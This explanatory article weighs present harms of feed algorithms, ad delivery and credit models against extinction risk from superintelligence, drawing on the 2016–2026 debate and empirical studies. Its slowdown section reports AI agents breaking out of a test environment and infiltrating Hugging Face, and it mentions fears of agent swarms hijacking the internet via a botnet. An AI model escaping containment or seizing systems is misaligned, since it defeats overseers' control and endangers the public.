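# Present harms of recommendation algorithms and generative AI compared with the risk from superintelligence

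## What is being compared, and how did the dispute arise?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks people usually associate with human thought, such as recognising a face, answering a question or judging whether a borrower will repay. Some of this software already harms people, and some researchers and the heads of several AI companies warn that later versions could escape human control and kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently without power over its own future. For about a decade, academics, journalists and executives have argued over how much weight each danger deserves and whether worry about extinction hinders efforts to deal with the harms AI does today.

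### The terms

A recommendation algorithm is software that chooses and orders what a person sees, such as the video that plays automatically when the last one ends. Generative AI produces text, images, sound, video or code on request, as when a student asks ChatGPT to summarise a chapter. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a generative AI system trained on large amounts of text. Banks, courts and hospitals also use a third kind of program, which scores people, for example by their likelihood of repaying a loan. Much of the evidence on bias comes from these scoring programs.

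Bias means that a system consistently treats or serves groups of people differently in a way its purpose does not justify. A voice assistant that keeps mishearing speakers with one regional accent is biased. Giving pensioners a discount is part of a ticket machine's purpose, so it does not count as bias. Present harms are the damage that AI systems in use today do to identifiable people or groups, such as a family who must repay their benefits because software wrongly flagged them as likely fraudsters.

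Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Chess programs already beat every human player, but only at chess; a superintelligence would have a similar lead in engineering, persuasion and scientific research at once. Definitions vary, however. Oliver, Schölkopf and colleagues, writing in The Conversation in June 2023, define it as AI that is superior to humans on all tasks, while The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026) defines it only as the theoretical point at which AI's capabilities exceed human intelligence.

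Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. "Catastrophe" is a broader term. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. If machines made every important decision and people could never take back control, that would count as existential even if no one had died.

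Two research communities, each also something of a political movement, have formed around these dangers. AI ethics centres on fairness, accountability and present harms. A typical project might check whether a bank's software turns down equally creditworthy applicants more often in one neighbourhood than in another. AI safety centres on loss of control, catastrophe and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. A typical project might check whether an AI system obeys an instruction to shut down while it still has a task to finish. The names are slightly misleading, since both communities care about safety and have ethical reasons for their work.

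### Now or later, certain or uncertain, limited or total

The comparison involves three separate questions: when a harm happens, how certain it is, and how much it destroys. People in the debate often combine them by contrasting present, certain and limited harms with a distant, uncertain and total one, but actual cases do not all fit one description or the other.

An opinion column in China Daily (2026) describes an unnamed case in which a teenager killed himself after spending hours discussing suicide with a chatbot that encouraged him. Such a death is certain, although how far the chatbot caused it is harder to establish, and its scale is small compared with human extinction. Other present harms are larger in scale. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) describe how the Dutch tax authority relied on AI-generated risk profiles when it wrongly accused families of fraud and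 demanded large repayments. Tens of thousands of families fell into poverty.

Present harms are not always certain either. In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly raise the possibility that algorithms built to keep people on their devices are contributing to a mental health crisis. They are right to state this conditionally, because the algorithms are already in use but their effect on mental health is a matter for research.

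On the other side, a catastrophe could come soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, a very large loss but well short of a total one. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, went further. The Times of Israel quotes him as writing that the people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

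AI could also cause mass death without being superintelligent. An essay in Noema argues that if a military put AI in charge of launching nuclear weapons, an unexpected error could kill millions, and that a flawed, not very intelligent system would be more likely to make that error than a brilliant one.

A long-term risk is not necessarily a speculative one, so a person who wants to deal with present harms first should say whether the reason is that superintelligence is far off or that the risk is uncertain. Timing is a weak reason if the forecasts of a few years are right. Even in 2023, when forecasts were longer, Brauner and Chan thought twenty years was a short time in which to build global institutions, and compared it with the horizons that people routinely use for climate change. Uncertainty is a stronger reason. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International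 AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, so anyone who fears that outcome is reasoning about systems that do not yet exist.

### The dispute from 2016 to 2025

The dispute took recognisable shape in October 2016, when Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo published *There is a blind spot in AI research* in *Nature*. They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI that year. They argued that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use. Hospitals, courts, banks and employers had adopted such systems, but there was no agreed method for measuring their lasting effects on the population. They cited a 2013 study of Google searches, in which first names common among black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-records searches than names associated with white people.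 They also cited a ProPublica investigation of software that American judges used to estimate the risk of reoffending, which found that the software wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

Crawford and Calo counted thought experiments about machines taking over among the valuable responses to AI, but complained that hypothetical cases had come to dominate public debate. They asked governments, foundations and companies to invest much more in studying how AI systems affect everyone they touch, at every stage from design to regulation.

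The tone of the dispute hardened in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. It combined near-term dangers, such as propaganda and the loss of jobs, with the more distant danger of minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Its proposed remedies included watermarks for synthetic media and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

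The letter's first reference was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper about the harms of large language models. Its listed authors objected within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with several of the letter's remedies, including watermarking, but wrote that it addressed none of the ongoing harms, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They traced the omission to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, and called it dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wanted regulation that would require companies to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for what their products put out.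 In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, described ignoring active harms as "a privilege that some of us don't have".

"None" was too strong, since the letter did raise propaganda and liability. On exploited workers and stolen data the criticism was fair.

A one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. This time the text did not mention present harms. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which appeared the next day, went beyond the charge of distraction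 by arguing that a focus on extinction might worsen more probable dangers, because rules against future rogue systems could entrench the companies whose leaders had signed. Mittelstadt and Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute had argued the same month that attention to imagined long-term risks does a disservice to people the technology is hurting now.

Brauner and Chan, who had helped write the statement and collect signatures, reported that the most common objection they heard was that it distracted from present harms. They argued that the choice between addressing present harms and future risks was a false one, because both have common causes.

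In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors closed, as Price and Connelly quote them, by calling narratives about existential risk fearmongering and "not constructive". Crawford and Calo's article in the same journal seven years earlier had called for more work on deployed systems. The editors instead wanted less talk of doomsday, which helps people harmed today only if that talk was making things worse for them. Price and Connelly thought it absurd to assume that nobody can worry about two things at once. They also held that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

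The camps were not entirely separate. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter proposing three US policies to address both current and future harms. By 2025 officials had turned their attention away from the risk of extinction. A writer for Brookings, the Washington research institute, noted the shift at that year's AI Action Summit in Paris and welcomed it for the time being, arguing that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks but still understand the existential one. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute began gathering signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports developing it.

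### The slowdown call of September 2026

The risk of extinction returned to the front pages a year later. On 8 September 2026 Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic, both former employers of his, of "gambling with our lives". The next day Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described how differently people inside and outside the laboratories understand such warnings. An AI researcher who gives a 10% chance of doom may mean mainly that the technology is unprecedented and the uncertainty is enormous. Most people would hear a warning about safety, because almost nobody would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing.

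Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He had thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Two developments changed his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, chiefly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And during testing at OpenAI, AI agents had broken out of their confined environment, reached the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei believed that a more capable and equally misaligned swarm of agents could have done catastrophic damage.

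Amodei proposed slowing the growth of capabilities, and said explicitly that this did not mean halting training. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk quickly agreed that the pace should slow. President Trump disagreed, and blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and a White House accord had backed similar steps across the industry. He now wanted legislation, including speed limits on AI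 that improves itself.

The objection of 2016 returned two days after the essay, when The Intercept published Natasha Lennard's reply, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026). Lennard declined to guess what the executives really believe, but wrote that talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient" way to avoid harms that everyone already knows about. She also found the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and support for classroom AI bans were both growing across party lines. Others focused on company interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei was sincere but thought every one of his proposals would benefit Anthropic.

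Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a milder complaint in November, in an interview with the Axios reporter Madison Mills. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," he says in Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, but he objects to how much of the attention it gets. He argues that if panic about AI settles on the fear that it will kill everyone, nobody will be able to discuss anything else, such as how to steer employers towards AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. Much of what worries Mollick has not happened yet, but he treats it as close to certain, describing it as "already going to happen".

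### The distraction claim

Lennard and Mollick disagree about a good deal, but both make the distraction claim, which is that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources from present harms. This causal claim means that if people had spent less time discussing and working on existential risk, present harms would have received more attention or resources. A person can accept the claim and still think extinction is a serious danger, as Mollick does, or reject it and think the danger is imaginary. Showing that present harms get too little of either is not enough to prove the distraction claim, because governments and companies might have neglected those harms anyway.

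What existential risk supposedly takes away differs from one critic to the next, and the claim is easier to test in parts.

As a claim about opinion, it means that hearing warnings of extinction makes people care less about bias, false information or lost jobs. An experiment can test this by showing the warnings to some people and not others, then asking both groups about present harms. Price and Connelly's remark about worrying over two things at once is a prediction of the result of such an experiment.

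The claim about money and researchers' time is that grants and staff for AI safety would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. Comparing the sizes of the two budgets does little to test this, because a donor who funds misalignment research might otherwise have spent the money on AI ethics, on malaria or on nothing. People whom AI harms today lose out only if the money would have gone to AI ethics. Testing the claim therefore requires evidence of what funders and researchers would otherwise have done.

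In law, the claim is that bills, regulators and summits focused on catastrophic risk displace rules on present harms, either by using up legislators' time or by letting them feel that they have dealt with AI. The record of what legislatures proposed, passed and dropped can help test this claim if we can distinguish bills displaced by a bill on catastrophic risk from those that would have failed anyway.

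## How do recommendation algorithms cause harm, and how strong is the evidence?

The distraction claim matters only if the harms that critics call neglected are real. Recommendation algorithms are a sensible place to start checking because they arrange the feeds that billions of people scroll through. Critics blame them for political hostility, for depression among teenagers, and for keeping job and housing ads from people who might want to respond. The evidence is much stronger for some of these charges than for others.

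### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

Early social media feeds were chronological, showing posts from the accounts a person followed with the newest first. Some platforms still offer a chronological feed. An algorithmic feed orders posts by a prediction of how the person will react to them.

The software first gathers candidates. It cannot score every post on a large platform in the moment it takes an app to open, so a quick filter cuts the pool down. In *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), the company now called X described taking about 1,500 posts from hundreds of millions, roughly half of them from accounts the reader did not follow. A second program then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this reader is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on, based on what the reader and similar readers have done before. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that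 the company has chosen, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Suppose a reader has a 0.10 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 0.04 and 0.03. If the company counts a reply as ten likes, A scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 and B scores 0.04 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.34, so B ranks first. If a reply counts the same as a like, A ranks first, with 0.11 to B's 0.07. The posts tie when a reply counts as three likes. The reader's habits are the same in every case, so the order depends only on the weight the company chooses.

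Platforms can give some reactions far more weight than others. The code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like and sharply lowered the score of any post the reader seemed likely to report. For some years, Facebook counted an angry-face reaction as five likes. According to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (2021), Facebook's data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. When the company cut the angry reaction's weight to zero in 2020, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and were as active as before.

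In the last step, the software records what the reader does and uses that record to make its next predictions. Someone who replies to post B to rebuke its author will probably see more posts like B, because the record contains the reply but not the reason for it.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Engagement is therefore a proxy for what readers value, and can be a poor one. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between the two on Twitter. In February 2023 they collected the posts that Twitter's algorithm had put at the top of about 800 users' feeds, along with the posts those users would have seen in a chronological feed. They asked the users how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

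Of the political posts selected by the algorithm, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said that the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their political opponents. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they did not prefer its political posts to those in the chronological feed.

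Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may have strengthened echo chambers, because people tended to ask for posts from their own side. People may also describe their tastes more flatteringly than they act on them, in which case their answers, like their clicks, are an imperfect guide to what they want. The audit is good evidence of what the algorithm showed people on one platform in one month. It did not follow them afterwards, so it cannot establish whether angrier feeds made them angrier about politics over time.

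### Political attitudes

To find out what effects a recommendation algorithm has, researchers have to change people's feeds and measure the results. The largest attempt took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American presidential election, when academics worked with Meta, the company that owns both. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months and compared them with users who kept the algorithm. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Users moved to the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. Their political attitudes and level of polarisation did not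 detectably change.

Meta's defenders could reasonably call this experiment the best evidence available at the time. But Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, while the experiment was running, so the algorithm being tested spread less misinformation than usual. And if years of algorithmic ranking have already changed someone's opinions or which accounts they follow, three months without it may not reverse those changes.

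*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility by switching some users onto the algorithmic feed and others off it. In 2023 X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, so the researchers did not need the company's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, about three quarters of whom had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment and the rest the chronological one.

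Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched from it to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index combining all the questions on policy and current events, they shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

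Switching the algorithm off changed none of these opinions. A small sample cannot explain the difference, since 3,759 people took part in this half of the experiment and only 1,206 in the half where switching it on had an effect. Switching the algorithm on or off did not change which party people identified with or their affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the opposing party).

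The researchers had a plausible explanation for the one-way effect. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists it had shown them. They would still see those activists if they later went back to a chronological feed, because it consists of the accounts a person follows. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each version of their feeds. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. Conservative posts appeared about 20% more often and liberal posts about 3% more often. The chronological feeds of people whom the experiment had moved to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched.

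Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out that the result reflects the kind of people who choose the chronological feed. X shows the algorithmic feed by default, so anyone on the chronological feed had deliberately switched. These people were slightly older and more often had a degree. The result held after adjusting for such differences, but people who want control over their feed may also differ in ways that no survey recorded, and may react differently when they lose it. The effect seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved, although the sample was too small to be sure. Several of the individual results look fragile on their own. The combined index is stronger, because if the algorithm had no effect, a shift that large would occur by chance only about 1 time in 250.

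A shift towards conservative opinions is not a harm, just as a shift towards liberal ones would not be. A person could still object that a private company's ranking formula should not shift users' opinions in either direction when they never asked for it. Political hostility is easier to call a harm, but the experiment found no effect on it.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found an effect in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, published in *Science* in 2025. They left X's algorithm running but changed how much hostile material participants saw. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a large language model, which checked every political post for eight features, such as support for political violence or for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile,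 and they made up about a tenth of the average feed before the intervention.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of observation and then seven of altered feeds, and 1,256 people finished it. The extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had its own comparison group with unaltered feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Relative to their comparison groups, those who saw fewer hostile posts warmed by 2.11 degrees and those who saw more cooled by 2.48. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties.

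Two points on a 100-point scale is a small change, even if it equals three years' worth of change in a week, and the margin of error on both figures extends almost to zero (from 0.15 to 4.06 points for the warming). The result is persuasive because the two halves of the experiment agree. Reducing the hostile posts and increasing them moved feelings by similar amounts in opposite directions. Three quarters of the participants also said they had not noticed any effect from the extension. Anger and sadness rose and fell with exposure too, but only in surveys that people answered while scrolling. By the end of the study, the difference in mood was no longer significant.

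The 2020 study and the X study both found no effect on polarisation, but this need not contradict the result from Piccardi and colleagues, because the experiments changed different things. Replacing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one changes everything at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook in 2020, it removed some uncivil posts but added more political ones. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile material, so no other change could offset the effect. All three studies are consistent with the view that hostile posts make people a little more hostile, that ranking formulas can control how many of those posts people see, and that replacing the whole algorithm with a chronological feed is a clumsy remedy.

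These results do not show that X's own algorithm makes Americans hate each other, because the researchers introduced the extra hostility in the 2024 experiment. They also complicate the usual explanation that a company's algorithm would favour hostile posts because those posts increase engagement. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones, and removing most of the hostile posts did not measurably reduce how much people used X. If that holds elsewhere, a platform could show fewer hostile posts without losing much usage, much as Facebook found when it reduced the weight its algorithm gave to angry-face reactions.

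The feed experiments also cannot detect effects that reach all participants equally, whichever feed they have. They change the feeds of a few thousand people for a few weeks or months while everyone else's stay the same. If politicians and newspapers have learned to write angrier posts because ranking promotes them, participants with a chronological feed are still exposed to those politicians and newspapers, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the effect. Studies in which people leave a platform altogether have the same limitation, but they test a larger change. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which giving up Facebook reduced political polarisation.

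### Harm to young users

Evidence about teenagers has come from court cases as well as research. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first of thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction to go to trial there. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury found negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube to be a substantial factor in causing her harm. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and both companies appealed in July. Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube had argued at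 the trial that it is not a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms in the US from liability for what other people post on them, so Kaley's lawyers focused their case to the jury on design. They criticised infinite scroll, which makes a feed endless, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. In both cases, a recommendation algorithm selects what appears next. But the verdict concerns the companies' conduct as a whole, so it doesn't show how Kaley would have fared with the same endless feed in chronological order.

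A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury agreed with state prosecutors that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and the penalty was $375 million. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that the $25 billion a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay in October was for misleading statements about how Facebook handled personal data, rather than for harm to children.

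Most of the other prominent cases have ended in settlements. In August, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland, the first of 29 states to try their claims. The jury was only advisory, and the judge would make the final ruling (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). Before she ruled, Meta agreed in the trial's second week to settle with 51 states and territories. The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* reported a guaranteed $12.1 billion over ten years, plus $5 billion if other large platforms adopt similar protections. A separate agreement with Texas brought the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

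The settlement also requires Instagram and Facebook to limit how long and when teenagers use them. The California Attorney General's Office describes default daily time limits and an overnight block that only a parent can lift. News From The States adds that the block runs from midnight to 6 a.m., that the apps must pause automatically, and that most of the changes must last at least a decade. If the companies introduce the changes at different times in different places, researchers may be able to test how the apps affect sleep and mood much better than any trial could.

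A second Los Angeles trial was due to test the claims of two more young women, aged 16 and 18, who said they had started using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other platforms at around 9. TikTok and YouTube settled with them first, and Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with the second woman two days after jury selection began. Snap, which owns Snapchat, followed on 2 November, as Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported, and the trial ended without a verdict. The first school district chosen for a trial had also settled with all the companies. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial is expensive and embarrassing even when it expects to win, so these settlements are weak evidence of whether the products caused the injuries.

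In a California civil case, jurors decide whether the defendant's negligence was more likely than not a substantial factor in one plaintiff's harm. A substantial factor must be more than trivial, but it need not be the only cause or even the main one. Scientists who study a population estimate how much better or worse off young people would be, on average, if they used social media less or if the platforms worked differently. The two answers can differ without either being wrong. Suppose a design feature lowers the mental health of one teenager in a hundred by two standard deviations and doesn't affect the other 99. The average effect is then 0.02 standard deviations, too small for most studies to detect, but a jury that heard the affected teenager's case would still be right to find in her favour. We also can't infer how common such harm is from thousands of lawsuits, because the people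 who sue are not a random sample.

Researchers disagree about the average effect of social media on adolescents' well-being. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-being and Digital Technology Use*, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) replied that this figure combined social media with television and other screens, and boys with girls. Using the same surveys, they found a considerably stronger link between social media and poor mental health among girls. Neither analysis can show which way the causation runs, because unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones.

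Two studies with better designs suggest a small harm. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used Facebook's gradual rollout to American colleges, which began in 2004. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived on their campus. Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid adults to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of a group of 100 up by about two places.

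These studies come closer to showing cause and effect, but their subjects were students and adults, while the plaintiffs in court were children when they began using social media. The studies also measured the effects of social media as a whole, rather than those of recommendation algorithms. Facebook did not introduce its news feed until September 2006, so it had no ranked feed for most of the period when it was spreading across campuses. Comparing themselves with other students' photographs may have been enough to harm students' well-being. Of the experiments described above, only the one by Gauthier and colleagues isolated ranking, and it found that turning the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on adults' well-being.

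A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in 2023 that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, though it thought social media could harm some adolescents. That conclusion is still a fair reading of the average effect, and it is compatible with the Los Angeles verdict. The evidence against recommendation algorithms in particular, as opposed to phones, late nights or other people's posts, is even weaker, mostly because hardly anyone outside the companies has been able to test the algorithms on teenagers.

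### Who sees advertisements for jobs, housing and credit

Advertising shows a different kind of harm, which people do not notice because they never learn about the advertisements they were not shown. The advertiser chooses a target audience and a budget. The platform then runs an automatic auction for each space in each person's feed. The winner depends partly on the advertiser's bid and partly on the platform's prediction of how likely that person is to respond, so the algorithm determines who in the target audience actually sees the advertisement.

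In *Discrimination Through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) showed that the audience that receives an advertisement can differ greatly from the one the advertiser targeted. They bought job advertisements on Facebook with the same target audience and budget, and measured who received them. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber industry jobs went to an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85% female, and those for taxi companies to one that was 75% black. Housing advertisements also reached audiences with different racial make-ups.

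The researchers tested whether users had caused the skew themselves by clicking on some pictures and ignoring others. They made some of their images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space while software could still read the picture. The delivery remained skewed, so Facebook's system was predicting from the image itself who would be interested, before anyone had a chance to show interest.

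A skew can also arise when the algorithm makes no prediction about interest and no one involved is prejudiced. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a gender-neutral ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries, and more than 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click. The researchers traced the gap to price. Retailers and other advertisers bid more to reach young women, so an algorithm trying to spend the budget efficiently showed the ad to more men.

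Unequal delivery of job advertisements may be legitimate when people differ in their qualifications. If fewer women than men hold a truck driver's licence, showing fewer women an advertisement for truck drivers may serve a legitimate purpose, and so would not be bias by the definition used here. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) accounts for this by comparing advertisements for pairs of jobs that need the same qualifications, such as delivering pizza for Domino's and delivering groceries for Instacart. Facebook showed the grocery job to a larger share of women than the pizza job, a difference that the ability to drive cannot explain. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that a platform can avoid it.

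In June 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over housing advertisements and agreed to build a system to bring each one's audience closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. The system measures the sex and estimated race of people who have seen an advertisement and adjusts later bidding to correct any imbalance. Meta later extended it to job and credit advertisements. Credit advertisements have had less outside scrutiny, and part of the problem there has come from advertisers. The Markup, an investigative technology news site, reported in 2021 that financial companies had aimed advertisements at particular age groups on Facebook, although the platform's rules forbade it.

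Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the new system with real advertisements. It reduced the imbalance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so some of the gain in equality came with a drop in how many people an advertiser could reach on a fixed budget. They also found that the settlement counts how often an advertisement appears, not how many different people see it, so a platform could meet the target by repeatedly showing the same advertisement to the same few women. The researchers built an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower price, which shows that the extra cost was avoidable. Court oversight of the settlement was due to end in June 2026.

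The settlement did not cover education or apply outside the United States. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann found in 2024 that Meta showed advertisements for for-profit colleges to a larger share of black users than comparable advertisements for public universities. In France, the campaign group Global Witness complained that Facebook showed advertisements for mechanic jobs overwhelmingly to men and those for preschool teaching jobs overwhelmingly to women. The country's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, concluded in 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements discriminated indirectly by sex.

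The evidence that advertisement delivery is skewed is stronger than most of the evidence about politics or mental health, because auditors controlled the advertisements, repeated the tests and ruled out the obvious innocent explanations. How much the skew harms people is less certain. Auditors counted who saw each advertisement, but nobody has followed the women who did not see the grocery job to learn whether they found another one.

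## Do algorithms make lending less fair?

Whether people get a loan, and at what interest rate, often depends on software that estimates how likely they are to repay. In 2023, American lenders turned down 16.6% of black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants for conventional home-purchase loans, according to federal figures cited in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026).

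Software did not necessarily cause that gap. Applicants differ in income, debts and credit history, and loan officers rejected black applicants more often long before lenders had computers. A fair test of an algorithm compares its decisions with how borrowers repay and with what a loan officer would have decided.

### How a model without race or sex can disadvantage a group

American law forbids lenders to base credit decisions on race or sex, so credit models leave them out, but other inputs can carry much of the same information. In a segregated city, an applicant's postcode is a good predictor of their race, and a model that lowers scores for certain postcodes may lower them for far more black applicants than white ones.

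Past decisions can also distort a model. A model trained to imitate earlier approvals will reproduce any prejudice the loan officers had. Training it on repayment is better, but lenders only have repayment records for people who got loans. If officers used to reject reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood, those records will contain few examples of people from that neighbourhood repaying.

People who have borrowed little have thin credit files, which make their scores less accurate. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this by linking the credit reports of 50 million Americans to property and mortgage records. To estimate whether rejected mortgage applicants would have repaid, they checked whether those people later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. A widely used credit score did 7% to 9% worse for minority and low-income applicants on a standard measure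 of how well a score separates people who default from people who don't.

Better software would not solve this. Blattner and Nelson tried training a separate model for each group and giving disadvantaged groups more weight, but neither narrowed the accuracy gap much. Differences in the credit records themselves, such as having only a few loans or a few years of history, explained about half of the gap. Blattner and Nelson also used a simulation of the mortgage market to estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates by roughly half. That estimate depends on assumptions about lenders, whereas the accuracy gap was measured directly from the data. The problem also tends to persist, because people who cannot get loans cannot build a record of repaying them.

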